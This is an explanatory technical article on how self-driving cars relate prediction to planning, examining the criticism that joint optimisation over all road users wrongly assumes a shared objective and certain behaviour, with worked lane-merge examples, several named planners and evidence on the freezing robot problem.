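# Joint optimisation over all road users in self-driving car planning: the shared-objective assumption and its safety failures

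## How a self-driving car predicts and plans

A self-driving car turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking commands, and most designs split that work into four stages. Perception uses cameras, radar and lidar (laser range-finding) to work out what is around the car. Prediction estimates where the other people on the road will go next. Planning picks a path for the car, and control makes the car follow it. Prediction and planning depend on each other because the car has to plan around what other drivers will do, which depends partly on what the car does.

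The ego vehicle is the self-driving car that does the planning. A surrounding road user is any other driver, cyclist or pedestrian whom the ego vehicle does not control but whose movement matters to its plan.

A lane merge illustrates most of the ideas that follow. The ego vehicle is driving in dense traffic and needs to merge into the next lane, where the only usable gap is just in front of another car. That car's driver may yield by slowing down, which opens the gap, or may keep their speed, which leaves it too small. The ego vehicle does not know which the driver will do. It has no radio link to the other car, so it can learn about the driver's intentions only by watching how the car moves.

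### Trajectories, costs and forecasts

A planner produces a trajectory, which specifies where the ego vehicle will be at each future moment. The planning horizon is how far into the future the trajectory extends. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026), a planner developed largely at the engineering company Bosch, uses a four-second horizon divided into 40 steps. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 55 metres in that time. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) uses an eight-second horizon with coarser steps. If the horizon is too short, the planner can't account for the end of the merge, but a long horizon makes it rely on forecasts of what people will do many seconds from now.

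Many planners generate a batch of candidate trajectories and keep the best. For the merge, the batch might include moving over at the present speed, accelerating into the gap, and slowing down to slot in behind the other car. The planner ranks them with a cost function, a formula that gives low scores to safe, comfortable progress. Engineers either write the formula by hand or fit it to recordings of human drivers. In *Rethinking the Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning-Based Automated Driving* (2023), a review that supplies much of the vocabulary here, Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues warn that adding up several aims in one formula can sacrifice safety for the other aims. One precaution is to multiply the rest of the score by some of the safety terms, so that a smooth ride cannot make up for a collision.

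The planner cannot score any of the three candidates until it predicts what the other car will do. Moving over now scores well if the driver yields and very badly if they do not. The planner's behaviour model describes how surrounding road users will move and react. The crudest one in wide use assumes that every vehicle keeps its current speed and heading, so the driver in the merge scene never yields, whatever the ego vehicle does. This model is still hard to beat in ordinary traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues report that, before *INTERACT*, it was still the basis of the strongest planners that reasoned about other vehicles on nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real drives.

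More elaborate behaviour models are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. They typically predict several possible futures for each vehicle and give each a probability, such as a 60% chance that another car keeps its speed and a 40% chance that it slows. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of vehicles (ten cars with three possible futures each make 59,049 scenes), and many of these scenes are impossible because two cars occupy the same spot. Some networks therefore forecast all the vehicles together, which is called joint prediction. Joint prediction only forecasts what the vehicles will do, whereas in joint optimisation, the subject of the later sections, the planner chooses trajectories for the ego vehicle and surrounding road users together by solving a single optimisation problem.

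The ego vehicle executes only the first step of its four-second plan, then observes the road again and computes a new plan. This usual loop, which Rhinehart and colleagues describe, is called replanning. In *INTERACT*, the stages of one cycle take roughly a quarter of a second in total. If the ego vehicle starts to drift over and the other car speeds up, the ego vehicle can pull back under the next plan. A wrong forecast is therefore often harmless, but it does harm once the ego vehicle is in a position that no later plan can get it out of in time, such as half across the line with the other car alongside.

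### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Only some tests can show how often that happens. In an open-loop test, researchers give the planner a recording of a human drive and measure how far its trajectory is from the one the human took, but the planner never drives the car. If the human waited and merged behind the other driver, a planner that proposes to merge in front gets a poor score, and the recording can't show whether the other driver would have let it in.

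Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but their older distance measures are poor indicators of how well a planner drives. Hagedorn and colleagues cite findings that open-loop results do not correlate with driving performance. *LaWanle* (2026) reports that on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, the measure rewards a planner for simply extending the self-driving car's current motion. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), adds that such measures often fail to capture whether a planner avoids collisions or can recover from its own mistakes.

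Newer open-loop scores do better. They check whether a plan avoids collisions, stays on the drivable road and makes progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight planners and found that a score built from those three checks ranked them almost as a driving test did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The sample was small, and the study still found a gap. It suggests the gap arises because small deviations compound, as each one puts the car in a slightly less familiar position, from which it deviates further. *CriticalScenes* (2026) adds that a trajectory that looks reasonable beside a recording may behave differently when the car replans repeatedly.

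In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, usually in a simulator, and the scene evolves from its actions. How the simulator controls the other cars matters a great deal for merging. In some simulators, they replay their recorded movements, so the car in the next lane never yields and may run into an ego vehicle that has moved in front of it. In others, they follow a reactive rule, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. If simulated drivers always brake for cars that cut in, a planner that relies on being let in would look better than it is. To test whether a planner copes with uncertainty about the other driver, the simulator needs drivers who yield only some of the time.

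### Four ways to relate prediction to planning

Rhinehart and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted planners by who influences whom in the planner's calculations. Hagedorn and colleagues applied these four categories to research on planning with neural networks. In this literature, the "human" is the surrounding traffic, the "robot" is the ego vehicle, and the "leader" is whoever's behaviour the planner settles first. Hagedorn and colleagues' review covers only vehicles that do not communicate by radio, and leaves out pedestrian forecasting.

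A **predict-then-plan** ("human leader") planner forecasts the other car's motion first, then fits the ego trajectory to the forecast. In the merge, it forecasts a good chance that the other car will keep its speed. It cannot represent that its own movement could change this, so it waits. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) describes most existing systems as predict-then-plan. Their typical fault is excessive caution. In dense traffic, where merging into any gap depends on another driver's cooperation, the ego vehicle may not move at all, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem.

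In **plan-then-predict** ("robot leader") systems, the planner forecasts how others would react to each candidate ego trajectory, then picks one. For example, it may move the ego vehicle over because it predicts that the other driver will brake in response. The review finds few driving systems built this way and considers them prone to overconfidence, since the chosen plan doesn't allow for a driver who fails to brake. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast, with forecasts that depend on the ego plan leading to more aggressive driving and forecasts that ignore it leading to more passive driving.

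In **joint optimisation**, the planner compares pairs of trajectories, one for the ego vehicle and one for the other car, and scores each pair with a single cost function that counts the progress of both. The best-scoring pair may well be the one in which the other car slows a little and the ego vehicle merges in front. The ego vehicle then follows its own trajectory from that pair.

In **mutual influence with uncertain reactions** ("co-leader"), the planner assumes that the other driver will respond to the ego vehicle but treats the response as uncertain. It plans to edge towards the line, then merge if the other car slows or drop back if it does not. A plan with such branches is called a contingency plan. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from human driving, in which a driver nudges towards the next lane to induce the car behind to yield.

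The categories do not cover every system. As Guan and colleagues describe, many recent systems train perception, prediction and planning together for the final driving task, and some never output a forecast. The final version of the review adds a fifth category, "implicit", for networks that map the scene directly to a trajectory for the self-driving car. Researchers can find out what such a network has learned about other drivers' reactions only by testing how it drives.

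The relation between prediction and planning seems to make a practical difference in merges. Distelzweig and colleagues ran *INTERACT* on 30 simulated lane changes, first with forecasts that depended on the car's own plan and then with forecasts that ignored it. The second version scored 4.4 points lower on a 100-point scale, mostly because it made less progress. On a larger set of difficult scenes of all kinds, the two versions scored about the same. Thirty scenes is a small sample, and the comparison does not include a joint planner, but the results are consistent with the idea that ignoring its own influence hurts a car's performance mainly when it needs another road user to make room.

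### The charge against joint optimisation

On that evidence, joint optimisation has an advantage, since it represents the other car's reaction. Hagedorn and colleagues object to how it does so. They write that solving for everyone's trajectory at once "erroneously implies" that the behaviour model for surrounding vehicles is "exactly known" and that every traffic participant optimises "this same global objective". An earlier version of the review used "assumes" instead of "implies". "Implies" is fairer, because the calculation treats both claims as true even if the engineers who build a joint planner believe neither.

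The criticism is that the planner wrongly assumes a shared objective and wrongly treats other drivers' behaviour as certain. Either error can occur without the other. A driver who always closes the gap is perfectly predictable but does not share the ego vehicle's objective. Another driver might be happy to let the ego vehicle in but fail to brake because they are looking at a phone.

According to the review, a particular problem arises when the planner also has a destination to reach. If the search over scenes starts from the requirement that the ego vehicle gets into the next lane, the planner seriously considers only scenes in which the other car's behaviour makes this possible. Finding such a scene does not show that the other driver will actually yield.

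The complaint goes back to Rhinehart and colleagues, who wrote more bluntly that a joint planner "erroneously assumes that it can control all agents", and that this can lead to "unrecoverable errors". Assuming control is slightly different from assuming a shared objective, but in the merge the two have much the same effect, because either way the planner picks the other car's trajectory and relies on that car to follow it. More recently, Distelzweig and colleagues say in *Driving is a Game* that joint methods often assume "centralized control or full compliance", and *INTERACT* says they assume that all vehicles follow a joint driving objective. These later papers add little independent support, because Hallgarten is an author of *Driving is a Game*, Hagedorn is an author of *INTERACT*, and both papers propose rival methods.

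The review counts as joint any network whose final layer outputs the ego plan and the forecasts for other vehicles together, even if the network minimises no explicit cost while driving. Often only the ego plan goes to the controls, and the forecasts serve mainly to improve training. It is a stretch to say that such a network assumes a shared objective. That criticism applies much better to planners that search for the trajectories that minimise one cost for all road users.

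The review says demonstrations have shown how joint planning can lead to "fatal errors". It cites simulator experiments by Rhinehart and colleagues that recorded near-collisions, so "fatal" is the review's word for what might happen on a real road. Later sections examine both parts of the criticism, starting with what a joint planner computes.

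## What joint optimisation over all road users computes

A joint planner looks for the combination of trajectories that minimises an objective function summed over all drivers. *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann and Stiller, 2017) presents a version simple enough to follow by hand. It is meant to let a car cooperate with human drivers without a radio link, for example where a road narrows and one of two oncoming cars must let the other through.

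### Adding up everyone's costs

Naumann and Stiller call a set of trajectories, one per vehicle, an ensemble. The cost of an ensemble X is

G(X) = Σᵢ [ Gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ]

where xᵢ is the trajectory of vehicle i. The term Gᵢ is that vehicle's own cost, which depends on its speed, acceleration, turning and position in the lane. The term Gᵢⱼ is a pairwise cost, which depends on how vehicle i's trajectory relates to vehicle j's.

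Each property of a trajectory has a preferred value, and the penalty for departing from it grows with the square of the deviation. Beyond a comfort limit, a second, steeper squared term is added, and near the physical limit an exponential term dominates. Firm braking therefore raises the total penalty somewhat, while braking harder than the tyres allow raises it so much that the optimiser will not choose that ensemble.

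The main pairwise cost depends on the time gap between two vehicles whose paths cross or overlap. The planner calculates how long after the first vehicle leaves the shared area the second would enter it at its current speed. If the second is 20 metres from the area when the first leaves, and is travelling at 10 metres per second, the gap is two seconds. Naumann and Stiller want the discomfort cost to be already high at about that gap.

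If vehicle i has right of way over vehicle j, the formula counts vehicle i's own comfort and discomfort costs again, multiplied by a factor u. This makes the cost of forcing a driver with priority to brake higher than the cost of forcing anyone else to. There is no separate penalty for breaking the priority rule, so the ego vehicle may still go first if it can do so without disturbing the driver with priority. The added cost is also finite, so if the car that should give way is too close to stop, the best ensemble is the one in which the car with priority brakes.

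Naumann and Stiller tested a T-junction and a narrowing, but the same arithmetic applies to the merge. The numbers below are invented and exclude the timing cost.

| Scene | Ego vehicle's cost | Other driver's cost | Plain total | Total if the other driver has priority (u = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle waits, other car keeps its speed | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ego vehicle merges in front, other car slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
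| Ego vehicle merges in front, other car keeps its speed | collision | collision | discarded | discarded |

On the plain total, the planner merges. With the surcharge it waits, and the switch comes at u = 2/3.

The last row matters most for safety because it shows what happens if the ego vehicle merges and the other driver doesn't slow. A joint minimum doesn't count this outcome against merging. The planner discards it as a bad scene and keeps the scene in the row above, as if it could choose between the two. But the ego vehicle moves the same way in both rows, and the other driver decides which one happens.

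Naumann and Stiller's program fixes each vehicle's path, so only the speeds vary. For each vehicle, it draws random sequences of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and computes the resulting speed profiles. It combines these into ensembles of one profile per vehicle, discards any that contain a collision, and scores the rest. With 100 profiles per vehicle, two cars give 10,000 ensembles and three give a million. Starting from the best score, the program takes the first ensemble that leaves the ego vehicle a way out if the others behave differently.

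Naumann and Stiller write that every traffic participant has "a different viewpoint considering optimality", and they planned to try different cost settings for different kinds of driver. The formula allows this because each Gᵢ can have its own shape. But the planner treats the sum of the Gᵢ as every driver's objective. It therefore predicts that the driver in the table will accept a cost of 3 because the ego vehicle saves 5, whether or not that driver cares about that saving.

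### Optimising all the trajectories at once

Random sampling becomes impractical when there are many vehicles and each can steer freely. In *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Chen, Veer and colleagues at NVIDIA instead used an optimiser that adjusts the trajectories of the ego vehicle and its neighbours together.

The planner begins with a forecast. A neural network predicts where the other road users will go, taking no account of what the ego vehicle is about to do. The optimiser may then move them off those forecasts, but has to pay for it. Chen and colleagues call it "obviously naive" to assume unlimited control over other road users, and the payment is their remedy. The planner minimises

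ηₑ × (ego vehicle's departure from its reference trajectory + its acceleration and jerk)
+ ηₒ × (others' departure from their forecasts + their acceleration and jerk)

The reference trajectory follows the centre of the desired lane at the desired speed. The weights ηₑ and ηₒ set how much the ego vehicle's costs count relative to everyone else's.

The solution must also satisfy constraints. Every road user starts from its current position and moves as a real car or pedestrian could, within limits on speed, acceleration and steering. Vehicles, which the planner treats as rectangles, may not overlap, and the ego vehicle must stay within the lane boundaries. The collision and lane constraints have some slack, so the solver can violate them slightly if it would otherwise find no solution.

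With a quadratic objective and linear constraints, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Steering and collision boundaries aren't linear, so the planner approximates them as linear around a first guess, solves the problem, and repeats the process around each new solution. To keep the problem small, it lets only six nearby road users move off their forecasts. It treats another ten as obstacles that follow their forecasts exactly, and ignores the rest.

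### What the weights do to the merge

A toy version of the quadratic program shows how much the plan depends on the weights ηₑ and ηₒ. Suppose the gap is 6 metres too short. The ego vehicle can add *a* metres by getting ahead of its reference trajectory, and the other car can add *b* metres by dropping back, so *a* + *b* = 6. The planner minimises ηₑ*a*² + ηₒ*b*². Suppose waiting for another gap has an objective value of 12ηₑ.

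| ηₑ | ηₒ | Ego vehicle supplies | Other car supplies | Cost of merging | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 m | 3 m | 18 | 12 | wait |
| 5 | 1 | 1 m | 5 m | 30 | 60 | merge |
| 1 | 5 | 5 m | 1 m | 30 | 12 | wait |

Raising ηₑ therefore makes the ego vehicle more likely to merge and assigns more of the adjustment to the other driver. Chen and colleagues similarly describe the ego vehicle as more selfish and intrusive when ηₑ is large and more altruistic when it is small.

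If ηₒ is very large, the other cars stay on their forecasts and the method becomes predict-then-plan, while if ηₒ is close to zero, the planner can move them freely. Interactive Joint Planning uses a hand-picked value between these extremes. The weights don't measure how willing a particular driver is to drop back 5 metres, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted trajectories have no statistical grounding. Grounding them would require recordings of the same scene with the ego vehicle doing something different, and such data generally don't exist.

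### Searching over ways to pass

An optimiser of this kind improves its first guess in small steps. If the guess has the ego vehicle merging behind the other car, small steps won't change it to merging in front, because the trajectories in between collide with that car. The planner therefore solves a separate problem for each distinct way of passing.

To tell these apart, the planner measures the angle through which the ego vehicle turns around each road user over the trajectory. If the angle is small, it labels the pair "stationary"; otherwise, it labels the motion clockwise or counter-clockwise. When the ego vehicle merges from the right, moving in front of the other car is counter-clockwise and dropping in behind is clockwise, provided the angle is large enough. A list of these labels, one per road user, describes a way through the scene. Chen and colleagues prove that any two trajectories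 with the same list can be deformed smoothly into each other without changing the list, so one starting guess per list is enough.

Six road users with three labels each would give 729 lists, most of them impossible. The planner uses only the lists that occur when it pairs sample trajectories for the ego vehicle with the forecasts, and it keeps the best pair for each list. In the published set-up, it then optimises six of these pairs and chooses the result with the lowest objective value.

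Chen and colleagues found the probabilities that the network attached to its forecasts "usually of bad quality" and ignored them. The penalty therefore keeps the other car close to a forecast, but not necessarily to the most probable one. Suppose one forecast has the driver in the merge slowing of their own accord. The gap then opens without any departure from that forecast, so the planner can merge without incurring the penalty. It will favour merging even if the network considered that forecast unlikely.

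### A learned cost, averaged over reactions

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Structured Reactive Planning*, learned much of the cost from recorded traffic. They worked at Uber's self-driving unit and the University of Toronto. Their formula has almost the same shape as Naumann and Stiller's:

C(Y) = Σᵢ C_traj(yᵢ) + Σᵢ,ⱼ C_inter(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Y is again a set of trajectories, one per road user. A neural network computes the individual costs from laser scans, maps and past motion. The interaction costs follow a fixed rule. A collision adds a constant penalty γ, and coming within 4 metres of another vehicle adds a smaller penalty that grows as the gap shrinks.

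Liu and colleagues call C an energy, because they convert it into a probability in the way physicists do:

p(Y) = exp(−C(Y)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Scenes with low cost are likely, and scenes with high cost are rare. Training adjusts the network so that what people did in the recordings comes out as probable. The same numbers can then serve as a forecast and as a planning cost.

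A fully joint planner would pick the scene with the lowest C, which under this formula is also the most probable scene. Liu and colleagues do something else. For each candidate ego trajectory y₀, of which there are 50 or 100, their planner computes

f(y₀) = E[ C(Y) | y₀ ]

For each trajectory the self-driving car could take, the planner averages the cost over everything the other road users might do in response, weighting each response by its probability. It then picks the trajectory with the lowest average.

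With the invented merge costs and γ = 5, if the ego vehicle merges, the driver either slows, at a cost of 3, or keeps going and collides, at a cost of 5. The formula gives these reactions probabilities of about 88% and 12%, so the average cost of merging is 1 + 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 5, or 4.2, compared with the joint minimum of 4. The possible collision now raises the cost of merging, but the ego vehicle still merges because waiting costs about 6.1.

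Liu and colleagues' planner can also weight interaction costs more heavily when it plans than when it forecasts. If it multiplies them by ten, the cost of merging is 9.6 and the ego vehicle waits. Under joint optimisation, the ego vehicle would still merge however large the multiplier, because the selected scene contains no collision cost for the multiplier to increase.

The average also has a weakness, because a larger collision penalty lowers the probability that the model assigns to a collision. The model assumes that everyone avoids heavily penalised scenes. If γ is raised to 20 and everything else is unchanged, the model's probability that the driver fails to slow drops to about one in 24 million, and the average is practically equal to the joint minimum. The protection the average gives therefore depends on how closely the model's probabilities match what drivers do.

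The planner also counts the other drivers' individual costs when it chooses a plan. Liu and colleagues describe this as extra responsibility that comes with extra control, because a planner that expects to influence others should take their costs into account. In a comparison version whose forecasts ignored the ego plan, those costs were the same for every candidate plan, so they did not affect the choice. The main version leaves out interaction costs between two other vehicles to save computation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore miss a case where the ego vehicle makes one car swerve into the path of another.

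### Networks that output everyone's trajectory

Other joint planners are neural networks that output everyone's trajectories in one go, with no sum of driving costs to minimise on the road.

The best-known example is *GameFormer* (Huang, Liu and Lv, 2023), which borrows from level-k reasoning, a theory of how people play games. A level-0 player ignores everyone else, a level-1 player responds to level-0 opponents, and so on. GameFormer first predicts a trajectory for each road user separately. In the merge, it might predict that the ego vehicle moves over while the other car carries on. In the next round, the network revises each trajectory in response to the others' previous ones, so the ego vehicle may hang back and the other car may slow. The planning version does four such rounds for the ego vehicle and its ten nearest neighbours. It produces six possible joint futures and takes the ego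 plan from the one it scores as most likely.

In training, road user i has its own loss (the quantity that training reduces) at each level k above zero:

Lᵢ = w₁ × (distance from what i did in the recording) + w₂ × (closeness to others' level k − 1 trajectories)

The first part is imitation. The second pushes each trajectory away from places where it might hit someone.

*GenAD* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2024) starts from camera images instead of a ready-made list of vehicles. Its network turns the images into a view from above and builds a token, a list of numbers, for the ego vehicle and each road user it finds. An attention step updates every token using all the others, so the ego vehicle's token can affect the one for the car behind. In training, a second network compresses recorded trajectories into a small space of typical shapes, mostly straight lines and smooth curves. When planning,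 GenAD samples a point in that space for each vehicle and turns it into positions one step at a time. It models interaction between vehicles mainly in the attention step, before it generates any trajectories.

Wu and Yu (2026), in *JPPD*, present a planner that goes further in coupling the trajectories. They built it for slow robots that share plazas and corridors with pedestrians, at speeds up to about 1.5 metres per second. They say urban driving would need more inputs, such as lanes, right of way and the intentions of others.

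JPPD starts with random noise in place of every trajectory and turns it into a plausible scene over 10 to 20 steps. For training, Wu and Yu mix a recorded scene Y₀ with noise Z to get (1 − ρ)Z + ρY₀, where ρ runs from 0 to 1, and train the network to output Y₀ − Z, the direction from the noise to the recording. On the robot, JPPD starts from new noise and follows the directions the network outputs. The robot's and pedestrians' trajectories can influence each other at every step, so the robot may yield in one sample and a pedestrian may slow down in another.

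JPPD also adds a safety cost while it samples. The cost rises when the robot enters space that is probably occupied or comes too near someone, and the sampler shifts the scene in the direction that lowers it. As the equations are written, the shift applies to the whole scene, so if the robot and a pedestrian are about to get too close, the sampler can move the forecast of the pedestrian as well as the robot. Changing the forecast doesn't change where the real pedestrian goes. After producing several scenes, the planner picks one using a score for the robot's trajectory that includes distance to the goal, smoothness, safety and how uncertain nearby people's movements are.

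### Does "shared objective" fit a network that imitates?

Hagedorn and colleagues count GameFormer and GenAD as joint optimisation, so the criticism that joint optimisation relies on a shared objective applies to these systems too. In borderline cases, their label depends heavily on architecture. If a network's forecasts branch off before the final layer and the planning layers come afterwards, they count the system as predict-then-plan. Moving an output to another layer may change how the network drives, but the output's position doesn't show what assumptions about other drivers' aims are built into the network.

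There is a formal argument for the label. Taking C = −log p turns any probability into a cost, so when GameFormer picks the most likely scene, it minimises a single function over everyone's trajectories, just as a joint planner does. But this function measures how usual a scene is. If drivers in the recordings seldom let anyone in, the scene where the driver yields gets a high cost, even if yielding would save time overall. Naumann and Stiller's sum, by contrast, favours the merge whenever the total is lower, however rarely drivers yield.

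GameFormer's training is also closer to separate objectives than to a common one, because it gives each road user a separate loss and takes the others' previous trajectories as given. Zheng and colleagues write that the objectives of prediction and planning are "essentially the same", by which they mean that both tasks produce a realistic trajectory. That claim is about the network's output, and it would be true even if the drivers had opposite aims.

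The criticism that a planner assumes a shared objective therefore doesn't apply to GameFormer or GenAD, and it applies to Interactive Joint Planning only to the extent that ηₒ is small. It applies partly to JPPD, which imitates recordings but then applies one explicit safety cost to all road users. Liu and colleagues' planner is hard to classify. Under the review's rule for borderline cases, a planner that forecasts reactions to each ego plan counts as joint if its cost includes the other road users' outcomes, as this one's does. But the review also describes joint optimisation as deterministic, and this planner averages over reactions.

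The other half of the criticism, that joint planners treat behaviour as certain, is better supported. Suppose GameFormer produced two scenes, one with a 55% chance in which the driver yields and one with a 45% chance in which they don't. It would use the ego trajectory from the first scene, and the second would not affect that choice. Huang and colleagues also tested a version with a refinement stage, which holds the forecasts fixed and adjusts only the ego trajectory to fit them. That stage is predict-then-plan by the review's definitions.

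Sampling several scenes, as JPPD does, helps only if the planner chooses among them carefully. If the score rewards the robot's progress, the planner can choose the one sample in which the pedestrian happens to step aside. The uncertainty term counteracts this by penalising routes near people whose movements vary a lot between samples.

### What the car does with the answer

The ego vehicle can carry out only its own part of any joint solution. Naumann and Stiller's program executes the ego trajectory from the selected ensemble. Interactive Joint Planning computes trajectories for up to seven road users and returns only the ego vehicle's. Wu and Yu's planner executes only the first segment of the robot's trajectory before sampling again.

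In the toy merge with ηₑ = 5, the full solution requires the ego vehicle to gain 1 metre and the other car to drop back 5. The ego vehicle carries out its part and starts to move over, but nobody has told the other driver to drop back. At the next replanning cycle, the planner checks whether the gap has begun to open. If it hasn't, the planner solves the same problem again from the new positions and may well assign the missing metres to the same driver.

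## The case for planning jointly

The argument for joint planning starts from the trouble a car gets into if its planner never allows for other road users making room. Joint planning still looks like a bad design when the car's plan keeps depending on space from a driver who hasn't moved.

Other road users react to the ego vehicle. A predict-then-plan system ignores this, so in dense traffic it can find every gap blocked and wait indefinitely. Joint planning is meant to fix this by computing the ego vehicle's movement and everyone else's together.

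Hardly anyone disputes that people react to one another. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2017) gives everyday examples of pedestrians who walk on into a space they expect to open, slow down for someone crossing, or go around an oncoming group. There is also fair evidence that planners get stuck if they ignore such reactions. The weakest step in the argument is from the need to account for reactions to the need for joint optimisation, because a planner can represent reactions in other ways.

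### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the problem for a robot moving through pedestrians. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a feasible path usually exists. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) stated that nearly every study before 2010 had forecast first and then planned.

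Engineers usually suspected that uncertainty was the cause. A forecast of where someone will be in one second is fairly precise, but the region they might occupy grows with each further time step. A few seconds ahead, the regions for a handful of people can cover the whole floor. Engineers tried to shrink these regions by modelling human movement better, or by holding the uncertainty at a low fixed level, reasoning that the robot would soon replan anyway.

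Trautman and Krause argued that this could not work in general. The fullest version of the argument is in Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013). For each candidate robot path r, the planner computes an expected cost

J(r) = E[ c(r, f₁, …, fₙ) ]

where f₁ to fₙ are the paths of the n people nearby and c adds the length of the robot's path to penalties for collisions. The average runs over everything the forecast allows. If the forecast is perfect, there is nothing left to average, and

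J(r) = c(r, f̄₁, …, f̄ₙ)

where f̄ᵢ is the path that person i will really take. The robot has to fit into whatever space those paths leave free. Each extra person takes up some of that space, so in a fixed area the cost of the best remaining path rises as the crowd grows. Putting the uncertainty back spreads each person over more of the floor, which Trautman argues can only make matters worse.

In the merge, suppose the cars in the next lane are 8 metres apart and the ego vehicle needs a 12-metre gap. A perfect forecast that those cars will keep their spacing rules out merging.

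### Testing the perfect-forecast claim

The argument holds for dense crowds, but it proves less than it may seem to. Trautman writes that the cost rises "without bound", but a car at the end of a slip road can usually wait for the traffic to thin, and that delay is finite. A perfect forecast over a long enough horizon would even show when the next usable gap will arrive. Trautman also acknowledges that better individual forecasts solve the problem below some density.

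The forecasts in this argument are also "perfect" only in a limited sense, because the formula keeps the paths f̄ᵢ the same whichever r the robot chooses. If the driver in the next lane would brake on seeing the ego vehicle edge over, a forecast that they will keep their speed is correct only while the ego vehicle stays where it is. The argument therefore shows that forecasts that don't depend on the ego plan can fail however accurate they are. This is a good objection to predict-then-plan systems, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer joint optimisation, since plan-then-predict systems avoid the problem too.

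Trautman rejects the alternative of forecasting how people will react to a given robot path. He writes that this amounts to assuming that they will all give way, and so that the robot can fully control the crowd, which would make it overaggressive and potentially dangerous. His claim seems too strong, because a forecast of reactions can include people who refuse to move. Rhinehart and colleagues later made a very similar criticism of joint planners.

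Trautman's own method treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It assigns a joint probability to the paths of the robot and the people around it, treats near-collisions as unlikely, and picks the most probable combination. This is joint optimisation, and the chosen combination may well include people stepping aside. Trautman replies that observations take precedence over the expectation of cooperation. If the robot approaches someone who isn't making room, its forecast changes as evidence accumulates, and it steers around them. He reports seeing this in his experiments. A slow robot has time to gather this evidence, but a car halfway across a lane line may not.

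Later papers often repeat the perfect-forecast claim, including Vemula and colleagues and Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*. Both cite Trautman's work for the claim and don't test it independently. Fan and colleagues' paper is more useful as a counterexample to the last step of the argument. They got their robot moving with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), using a network that turns laser scans, the robot's own speed and its goal directly into a velocity command. The network accounts for coordination with people without solving for anyone else's path.

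### When caution is unsafe

The best evidence that freezing does not make a robot safe comes from *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, in which Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a wheeled robot in a student cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd, between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. The team collected 488 runs over about three months. Customers barely noticed the first version of the robot, and people can hardly make room for a robot they haven't seen, so the team bulked it out to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

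A run counted as unsafe if the robot could not get through without a collision. An operator stayed within a few metres to stop the robot before it hit anyone. The planner that forecast each person separately was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. The best cooperative planner, an extension of Trautman and Krause's method, was unsafe in 19% of its 108 runs.

The threefold gap overstates the difference. Trautman and Patel's *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* reproduces charts from the trial that break the runs down by crowd density. Nearly half of the noncooperative planner's runs fell in the four densest groups, compared with about a fifth of the cooperative planner's. If the cooperative planner had faced the same mix of densities and kept its failure rate in each group, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs, still only half the noncooperative planner's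 rate. In the densest crowds, where people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, every planner failed consistently.

The danger came partly from the robot's efforts to keep out of the way. When its planner found no path through the crowd, it sometimes chose a long detour along the edge of the room, and in one run it hit the wall while trying to make way for people. A car's caution could also be dangerous. It might brake sharply for a driver who was about to yield, or stop at the end of a slip road when the driver behind expects it to go. These risks are plausible, but the cafeteria trial doesn't measure how large they are on a road.

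### Two cars on a narrow road

This over-caution has appeared in a real car. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) cites Bertha, an earlier self-driving car that forecast other road users' behaviour independently and then planned around it. Bertha handled a wide range of situations, but its own developers found it overcautious and sometimes rather like a learner driver.

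Naumann and colleagues reproduced the fault in its simplest form by simulating three cases in which two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. Only one car can pass at a time, and no sign gives either priority.

In the first case, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road, and each predicts that the other will keep its speed. Each therefore plans to go second and stops before the narrow stretch, so neither gets through. In the second case, both cars use the joint planner, an extension of Naumann and Stiller's program. Both compute the same order, so one goes through and the other follows. In the third case, one car uses the joint planner, but the other driver ignores it. The planner detects this and makes its car yield early, so the passengers avoid a sharp stop.

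The second case shows most clearly what joint planning can do, but it is also the easiest case for a joint planner. Both cars run the same program with the same cost function, so the assumption of a shared objective is true. The baseline also uses the crudest forecast available. A forecast that allowed for the other car slowing down might have avoided the deadlock without joint optimisation.

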